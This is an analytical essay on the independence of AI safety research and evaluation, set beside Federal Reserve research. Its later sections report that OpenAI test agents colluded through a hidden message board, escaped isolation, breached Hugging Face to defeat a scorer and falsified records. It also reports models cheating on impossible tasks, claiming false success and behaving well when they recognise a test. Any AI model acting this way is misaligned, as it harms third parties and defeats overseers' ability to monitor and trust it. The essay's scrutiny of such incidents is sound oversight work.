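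Their findings could affect interest rates. Suppose wages rise by 4 percent a year and output per hour by 1.5 percent, so that the labour cost of each product rises by about 2.5 percent. If AI raised productivity growth to 3 percent, that cost would rise by only about 1 percent, and the Fed could lower interest rates with less risk of inflation. Warsh said in 2025 that AI could justify rate cuts for this reason. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, has warned that spending on AI could push demand above supply first, which would be a reason to raise rates. Companies that borrow to build data centres, and their investors, would gain if Warsh is right.

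At a Senate hearing in July, Tina Smith asked Warsh who on the panel knew the job market from the workers' side. Warsh called it a fair question, pointed to Jones's research on how new technology affects employment, and said the panel would also hear from workers and employers. FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* quotes him as saying, "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people." That limits the damage a biased report could do, but the committee still has to know how far to trust the panel.

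The panel appeared in public on November 16, at a half-day symposium in San Francisco. This was the first public look at any of the five task forces, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. Warsh was due to moderate three of the four sessions and close the day in conversation with Andreessen and a former commerce secretary. Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff had drawn up, ranging from broadly shared gains to disappointment with AI, and stressed that they were not predictions.

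Andreessen said that both "utopians and the doomers" would be disappointed by AI's economic effects. He argued that consumer electronics and media adopt new technology quickly, while regulation and subsidies hold it back in health care, education and housing. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* concluded that the Fed can do little about most of these barriers because Congress and state legislatures control them. The free-market think tank likes much of Warsh's agenda but worries that the interest in AI will give the Fed more discretion. Credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of about ten, so officials could find one to support almost any interest rate.

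### Still waiting in December 2026

None of the panels appears to have published its findings by early December. At the end of October, Warsh expected the balance sheet recommendations to reach the policy committee early in 2027, and Reuters reported that little was known about that panel's work. In *Warsh Promised Regime Change at the Fed*, dated December 3, Richter (2026), a blogger who wants the Fed to hold far fewer assets, was still waiting for the recommendations and thought that more might emerge at the December meeting or in January. Richter also noted that the Fed's assets had barely changed since August.

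Six months is a short time to review so much, so the delay is not a sign of failure. Some committee members had doubted from the start that Warsh's timetable allowed enough time for discussion. According to NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027, Eyes Price Stability*, Warsh has since set aside one of the committee's 2027 meetings for strategy alone, with no vote on interest rates. He plans two such meetings in 2028.

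## Who employs and funds researchers on AI alignment

A language model, the kind of system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learns from a large amount of text and then from further training that rewards some answers over others. The rewards are imperfect. If the people rating the answers like to be agreed with, the model learns to agree with them even when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Another fault is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a test without doing the intended task. Alignment researchers look for such faults, try to explain them from the model's internal workings, and devise training to remove them.

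White asked who employs monetary economists, who pays outside researchers, who controls publication, and which questions get studied. The same questions apply to AI alignment researchers, many of whom work for the companies that sell the models. The available counts are rougher than White's, and nobody seems to have published a matching survey of editors and referees.

### A third of the papers and most of the citations

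*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to White's count. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, released between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, a category that includes alignment but also privacy, bias and policy. The paper compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

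Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It held nothing from Anthropic, so the team added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. They picked out possible safety papers by keyword, then had an OpenAI model check the selection and sort the papers into eight subjects. When a paper's authors came from several institutions, the team divided the credit, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half its citations.

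| Measure | Five companies | Six universities | Companies' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 | 33% |
| The same, with credit divided | 255 | 438 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, with credit divided | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 | 60% |

The companies wrote about a third of the papers, close to the Fed's share of American articles in the two leading monetary journals. The companies' papers were cited far more often, an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Within safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

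Citations measure influence better than White's article counts, but a few papers can dominate the totals. The data don't include an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, more than MIT's total for all its generative AI research. Including it would raise the companies' share from 60 to 63 percent.

The bigger problem is the choice of institutions. If Strauss and colleagues had added Oxford, Cambridge and Tsinghua, the companies' share of papers would have fallen. They also left out nonprofit research groups, government institutes and Chinese developers. Their figures show that five companies have more citations than six leading universities, but not what share of the whole field's research the companies produce.

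White and Grim both worried about journal editors with ties to the Fed. AI researchers depend much less on journals. They post preprints, which are papers released before peer review, and other researchers cite these immediately. A developer therefore can't stop a critic from publishing by having its staff edit journals. But it can also publish its own work without outside review. The research posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites are a bit like the Fed periodicals in White's count, since the employer decides what appears there.

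### Newer counts of papers and staff

The field has grown quickly since 2020. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten large conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. The counts are not broken down by employer, but a handful of companies are unlikely to have produced all that growth.

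An online tally of safety papers shows a similar pattern. In 2026 the organisations and funders usually associated with AI safety, including the large developers, accounted for only 150 of 954 papers. The figures depend heavily on how papers are counted. Google DeepMind was the main source of 42 papers, slightly fewer than MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, or Mila, a research institute in Montreal, but its staff co-wrote 107. OpenAI's staff co-wrote 74 and Anthropic's 51, often as advisers on projects that others led. This gap resembles the one between White's narrow and broad ratios, although co-writing a paper is a much closer tie than many that White counted.

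Staff numbers are harder to find because developers don't publish lists of their safety researchers. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

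About 600 people worldwide were working full time on technical AI safety, according to a rough estimate from 2025. Together, the two figures would mean that four companies employ around 60 percent of these specialists, more than the Fed's share in White's comparison with the top 50 economics departments. But different people made the estimates, a year apart and with different definitions of safety work, and the worldwide figure probably leaves out many of the developers' own staff. A share of about half is plausible, but nobody has measured it properly.

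Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that most expertise in the safety of the newest models is inside the companies that develop them. They give no figures, and Andrew Freedman runs an organisation that wants more of this work done outside those companies. They also think outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise needed to check the companies' work.

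### Which questions get studied

Company research concentrates on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues found that universities did nearly all the research on ethics and bias that other researchers cited. They also found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers had titles or abstracts containing words linked to problems that arise once people are using a model, such as medical errors, misinformation and breaches of copyright.

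Those two percentages are close, so the gap is mostly in the field as a whole. Companies and universities differ more on individual subjects. About 0.5 percent of company papers dealt with misinformation, compared with 1.5 percent of university papers, and the figures for medicine were similar. Accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding mistakes, was the subject of 1.6 percent of company papers and 0.8 percent of university papers. Customers want accurate answers, so a company gains more from research that reduces mistakes than from a paper on how its product spreads false stories. The numbers are small (8 company papers on misinformation and 24 on accuracy), but the pattern is what one would expect if commercial interest shaped the choice of subject.

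Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with human extinction, which directs attention to the model itself rather than how people use it. Their data can't separate the two. A third explanation is that the developers hold the records of what people ask their models and what the models answer, so a university team that wanted to study misinformation in practice might have no data to study. That would help explain why universities also publish so little on these subjects.

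Silva's figures suggest an even sharper divide, with 11 percent of safety papers mentioning harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Much of this difference follows from the definitions, because Silva put each paper in a single class and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. The finding that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements depends less on these definitions. A field that works this way will tend to study faults that a computer can score.

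People outside the AI developers also help set the research agenda. In May 2026 Singapore brought researchers together to agree on priorities. The resulting document, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Four of those listed worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The priorities include harm to users' mental health and monitoring models after release, which are among the subjects that companies had studied least. Doing this research is harder than agreeing on it, since much of the data needed belongs to the companies.

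### Grants, fellowships and access to models

Developers also fund researchers they don't employ. In December 2023, OpenAI and a partner offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Graduate students could apply for $150,000, half for living expenses and half for computing and other research costs. Computing is a larger part of this support than it ever was of the Fed's support for visiting scholars, because experiments on large models are expensive.

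Anthropic runs a fellowship in which early-career researchers spend several months on a project with advice from its staff. It often publishes the work on its website. Chen Yueh-Han, a fellow who also gives a New York University email address, wrote one such paper in 2026 with a researcher at Berkeley and an Anthropic employee. Anthropic would get two-thirds of the credit under the method that Strauss and colleagues used, but readers could reasonably call it either a company paper or a student's paper. Like White's visiting scholars, a fellow might have written the same paper without the fellowship, and might also hope for a job afterwards.

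Charitable foundations offer an alternative, but not a very varied one. In the online tally of safety papers, 120 credited funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, while 10 credited the next most common philanthropic funder. Researchers who avoid the developers' money may therefore rely on a single foundation, and would have reason to care about its opinions too.

Governments have also begun to employ and fund alignment researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, has its own alignment researchers, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for outside research, with Anthropic among the backers. Its staff have been free to criticise the idea of using AI to do alignment research, which is popular with developers. Four of them argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that this could leave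 people wrongly convinced that a dangerous system is safe. Unlike a developer, a government employer doesn't sell the models, though it may have a house view of its own.

No published figures break down the outside funding by source, so it isn't possible to say what share of independent researchers the developers support.

Outside researchers need some kinds of access that they usually can't buy. A researcher who pays to use a commercial model can send it questions and read the answers, but usually can't see the numbers inside the model that produce them, or how other people use it. Developers sometimes grant more access to academic partners. Strauss and colleagues say these arrangements are typically restrictive and require the company's approval before publication, though they don't say how many they examined. A company can therefore block a paper by a university scientist who accepts such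 terms, even though it doesn't pay her salary.

Developers can reasonably reply that the newest models exist only inside the companies. Somebody has to study them before release, and the staff who built them are best placed to do it. A new fault may also appear inside a company months before any outsider could find it.

However, some developers release open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and examine. The Singapore AI Safety Institute estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured. University researchers can therefore study the internals of a model nearly as capable as the latest commercial one, but they still can't check a developer's claims about a particular closed model.

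### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The best-documented recent dispute over publication at an AI developer concerns OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the damage AI might do to the economy. Four people made this claim anonymously and said the reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reposts the opening of the report.

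One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo reported that he then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work.

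These accounts all rely on WIRED and its four sources, so they don't confirm one another. The reported message is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints because it gives a named researcher's reasons at the time. Earlier, in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the team that included its economic researchers and moved them elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). Companies can make such changes without any improper motive.

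The *New York Times* published a second report in the spring of 2026. According to *AI Politics 13*, a commentary by Saunders that is critical of OpenAI, anonymous sources told the newspaper that Chris Lehane had stopped or sidelined five lines of research. Lehane joined OpenAI in 2024, and Saunders describes him as a lobbyist. The research dealt with AI's effects on the environment, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts.

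Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," and according to Saunders he did not deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research a lower priority. This is the closest the company came to confirmation. It supports the claim that managers steered the research, but not the claim that they did so to hide bad news. As Saunders admits, it may well be too early to forecast the long-run effects of such a new technology.

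The sources also described a rule that OpenAI would not release findings about a problem until it had a solution. Such a rule would mislead readers about how many problems remain unsolved. If researchers found ten problems and the company solved four, outsiders would read about the four solved problems and have no way of knowing about the other six.

The dispute shows that a developer can hold back unwelcome research, but it concerned economics, so it doesn't show how often this happens in alignment. Developers can also keep papers private because of competition. Strauss and colleagues, whose data show a steep fall in Google DeepMind's output between 2023 and 2024, cite a report that the company may be withholding papers so that rivals can't use them. But output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, while the conferences in Silva's count were accepting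 a third more papers, so part of the fall may come from gaps in the database.

Developers can reply that they also publish findings that reflect badly on their own products. Anthropic has released research on people who let Claude make personal decisions for them and regretted it. It has also released an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their work less well and did not finish much faster. Developers also report some of their models' worst behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite company documents in which, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

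These are serious admissions, and a company that only wanted good publicity would have kept them quiet. But they also help a developer that wants to be known for taking safety seriously, and Saunders thinks Anthropic's brand rests partly on publishing bad results. A company can also promise to fix these faults in its next model. A staff paper arguing that the company shouldn't build the next model at all would be a stronger sign of researchers' freedom, and closer to what White looked for and never found in Fed publications.

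### When the models do the research

Developers now want their models to do some of the alignment research. Models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether they can speed up alignment work to the same degree. It introduces *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The study reported that AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, did better on this problem than human researchers.

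In August 2026 the fellow Chen Yueh-Han and his two co-authors published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 ten well-known faults to reduce, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, wrote it up, and had another copy of Claude check its code. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared what they learned and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

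The score for each test was

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect result. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the team combined them with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. With two tests, closing 80 percent of the gap on one and 5 percent on the other gives 20 percent, while an ordinary average would give 42.5.

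For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting an agent from a human idea did not help it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

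Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the paper, that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours and one attempt, with no chance to see a result and improve on it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The new title also drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure.

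Anthropic's Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code and checked for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. If the checker tends to miss the same things as the agent it is checking, the true rate is higher. In a last experiment, which outsiders can't repeat without Anthropic's help, the team had a different Claude model retrain an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

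Bowkis and colleagues had warned about shared mistakes three months earlier. Suppose three checks of a model each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. If the same AI does all three and has a blind spot, they could all miss it as often as once in 10. Reviewers who treated three favourable reports as independent would then be far too confident, even if no person or AI had tried to mislead them. Central bank economists who all learned from the same models had a milder form of this problem when inflation rose in 2021.

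Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument, and it is part of the reason they chose faults that could be clearly tested. Their main experiments used small open-weight models from five organisations other than Anthropic, and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents. Another group could repeat most of the work and check for cheating with a rival company's model, which would be better than having Claude check Claude.

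It would still depend on a developer if it wanted the most capable models to do the research. Cunningham could take what he knew to METR when he fell out with OpenAI, but Anthropic owns Claude and can change it, charge more for it or withdraw it.

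## Who judges whether a frontier AI model is safe

Developers also judge whether their own models are safe enough to release. They usually publish the judgment in a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and what they concluded. Outsiders do some of the testing, on terms the developer has accepted. A system card can therefore include some claims that outsiders have checked and others for which readers have only the developer's word.

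### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers three dangers under the company's own safety policy.

| Danger | Anthropic's conclusion | Outside evidence cited in the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help make known weapons, but not new ones | None |
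| Faster AI research | No sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development because of AI | Outside testing "consistent" with this |
| Misalignment | Low risk of catastrophic harm | None; Anthropic refers to its own August risk report |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside testers, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days and set it five tasks, including a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR took no fee. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

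METR examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy, or assess the model's alignment. The word "consistent" is therefore imprecise. Anthropic's claim is about a doubling of the rate of progress, so that a year's progress would take six months. An outsider who finds no dramatic change might be looking at research that runs 1.5 times as fast, or even 2.2 times, depending on what counts as dramatic.

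Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the ratings wrongly credited Claude with 5 percent of the work that people lead, a true share of 22 percent would appear as about 26. But the same error would have made the February figure at least 5 percent, so it can't explain much of the rise if the same model rated both months. A change of rating model could, and outsiders can't check that without seeing the work.

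The verdict on misalignment depends most heavily on the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases it on several claims: the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, the expected harm from known faults is low, and an unnoticed severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic lists ways the assessment could be wrong and includes a review of it by Claude.

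One of the listed weaknesses is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2 percent, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Outsiders can look into this too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI developer. The team also examined how well the models could tell a test from real use. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic showed it some unpublished evidence. Outsiders have therefore reviewed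 the company's arguments about misalignment, although it cites no outside reviewer for this conclusion in its summary for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic has made its verdict less favorable at least once. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the company had disclosed several incidents.

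The card for Opus 5.5 also reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any of the others when Anthropic tested them as agents without its usual safeguards. The launch announcement gives more prominence to the model's record score on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. The two results come from different tests and can both be true, but many more customers will read the announcement than the card.

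In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that current models are too capable for Anthropic's tests of autonomy, which leaves the company judging by "vibes". Earlier in the year, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objected that Claude did most of the evaluating, and that Anthropic relied on a survey of its own employees when its tests could no longer rule out a higher level of danger. One team at Anthropic evaluates a model and another criticises the evaluation, but the chief executive makes the final decision. Even so, thezvi thinks every other developer's system is worse.

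### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. Most of the agents involved in what followed ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

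OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart and off the internet. Some agents that were stuck found a place to leave messages for others. They then got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the attack peaked, and publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

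At first OpenAI (2026) promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. On July 29 it added that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, would assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI's report and the outside assessors' report came out on August 26.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside analysis as a single report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits it to two independent firms. The three describe in unusual detail how they worked, so readers can see how much control OpenAI had over them.

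### What the investigators could see

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. This left out the agents' first message boards in May and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI added the one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators thought it had, because agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the breach, or whether its planned changes would help.

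Within those limits, they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their step-by-step reasoning.

The investigators did not have most of this at the start. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample tends to miss agents that saw the message board and left it alone. The investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check these, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over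 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised METR's view of the requirements for such an investigation. OpenAI met some of them.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| To run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model, behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
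| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could check how the model behaved in slightly different conditions.

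Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the three investigators could not read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They caught some of its errors after a delay and expected that there were others. To use a rival developer's model instead, they would have needed OpenAI's permission to share its records with a competitor.

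### Where the two reports differ

The two accounts differ most clearly on the agents' motive. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary driver was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents believed it would check whether they had found their answers in the permitted way.

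OpenAI's account includes this second motive further down, so the two reports don't flatly contradict each other. But the difference in emphasis matters for preventing a repeat. Keeping answers off the internet would help if the agents were after the answers, but if they were trying to deceive the scorer, they might have gone after anything with information about it. They were also mistaken, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

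A reader who saw only OpenAI's quotations from agents could easily overestimate how many refused to join the attack. OpenAI quotes agents that refused and called the attack unethical, and it concludes that some ethical limits could survive. But the investigators counted 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Many of those that joined recognised that they were doing something wrong.

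The outsiders also reported that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained some falsified records of what the agent had done. These cases were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. OpenAI's blog post on the incident does not mention the falsified records, although they affect how far a developer can trust its own logs.

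OpenAI disclosed failures that the outsiders had agreed not to examine. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing this again, and the staff on call advised against stopping it because they saw no need, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI wrote in that report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

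OpenAI's more reassuring claims are harder to accept without a check. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that its ordinary product settings can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that it would detect a different one. Outsiders could test both claims on new cases, but neither claim was part of the investigation.

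Forlini also noticed that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators partly fill this gap by reporting that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that other methods would fail.

### Who could edit the outsiders' report

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. In a private report to OpenAI, they had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. For reasons of intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 of these word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others.

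OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose it, and they wrote that it had not. This is better than the arrangement for Reserve Bank articles in the 1980s, when readers could not tell that the Board's staff had asked for a deletion.

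In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

This is an unusual form of career concern, because METR's staff didn't need promotions from OpenAI but METR does need to be invited back. METR's candour makes the report more trustworthy in one way, since readers know where it might be too lenient, but they still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

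### Other tests by outsiders

METR is best known for its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not consider the figures robust. A developer might have preferred a single number for its system card, but reporting that the measurement had failed was more useful to everyone else, because any one of the three figures would have looked reliable on its own.

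The UK AI Security Institute got a less favorable result for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released after the breach. The institute tested a prerelease version with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of the simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

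This result is awkward for OpenAI, which had said in August that it was already building lessons from the breach into its next generation of models. But the number of completed attacks depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness. Suppose both models tried such an attack in 40 percent of runs. If Sol succeeded in 16 percent of its attempts and Astra in 73 percent, the results would almost exactly match the institute's, even though Astra was no more willing to misbehave. Separating skill from willingness would require counting the failed attempts too, though the completed attacks are what matter to anyone whose systems Astra might attack.

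### A benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Developers can also influence outside judgment by paying for the test. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. It measures ability, not safety, but investors, journalists and forecasters use such scores to judge how fast AI is advancing.

Epoch introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. It disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, compared with around 2 percent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had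 access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

Epoch's answer was to set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. If a model does much better on the other problems than on these, it may have learned from the solutions. The check can only catch a large effect, however. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error on a sample of 50 is

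√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06

or 6 percentage points. A difference of 5 or 10 points could easily be chance.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 and got about 10 percent, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The original claim may still have been true, since OpenAI may have given an earlier version of the model more computing time, and the two tests used somewhat different sets of problems. Epoch's test shows that a funded organisation can publish an unflattering result about its funder. Epoch could do so because it had its own access to the model and OpenAI had no power to stop publication. However, Epoch made a mistake in accepting a contract that kept the funding secret.

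### Pay, access and the next invitation

METR does best on financial independence. Its policy is to take no money from developers for assessments like these, though it accepts free use of their models. It estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but the investigators used the credits to analyse OpenAI's records and could not have spent them on salaries.

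METR is in a weak position on appointment and access, because OpenAI and Anthropic decided to invite it and what to show it. Both companies could also ask for changes to the text, although METR could refuse to put its name to the result. The outside leaders of the Fed's task forces likewise depend on the Fed's staff for evidence, but their position is stronger because the Fed is a public institution with a duty to Congress.

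The UK AI Security Institute avoids several of these problems because the British government appoints and pays its staff. A developer can't end the institute's funding after a bad result. But the institute relies on developers to hand over a model before release and switch off its filters, so it too has a reason to keep them cooperative.

A separate objection is that the outside evaluators are too close to one another. The joint report lists Ryan Greenblatt as Redwood's chief scientist in the version on Redwood's website, while in METR's copy Wijk and colleagues describe him as a Redwood staff member who was contracting with METR. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the two organisations did not reach their conclusions separately. Evaluators who refuse money from developers may also depend on the same charitable foundation for funding.

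The usual reply is that very few people can do this work. The World Bank panel defended its choice of readers in the same way. Three people who had never studied misbehaving agents would probably have learned much less in six days at OpenAI.

I find this reply a convincing defence of shared staff, but a much less convincing one of the terms. A shortage of experts doesn't explain why the company under investigation should choose the dates, approve the questions or comment on the tone. Developers do have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that a criminal could use, but a third party could decide which passages to remove to protect them. The harder problem is that these investigations are voluntary, so an evaluator who insists on stricter terms may get no access.

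### Embedded evaluators and auditors

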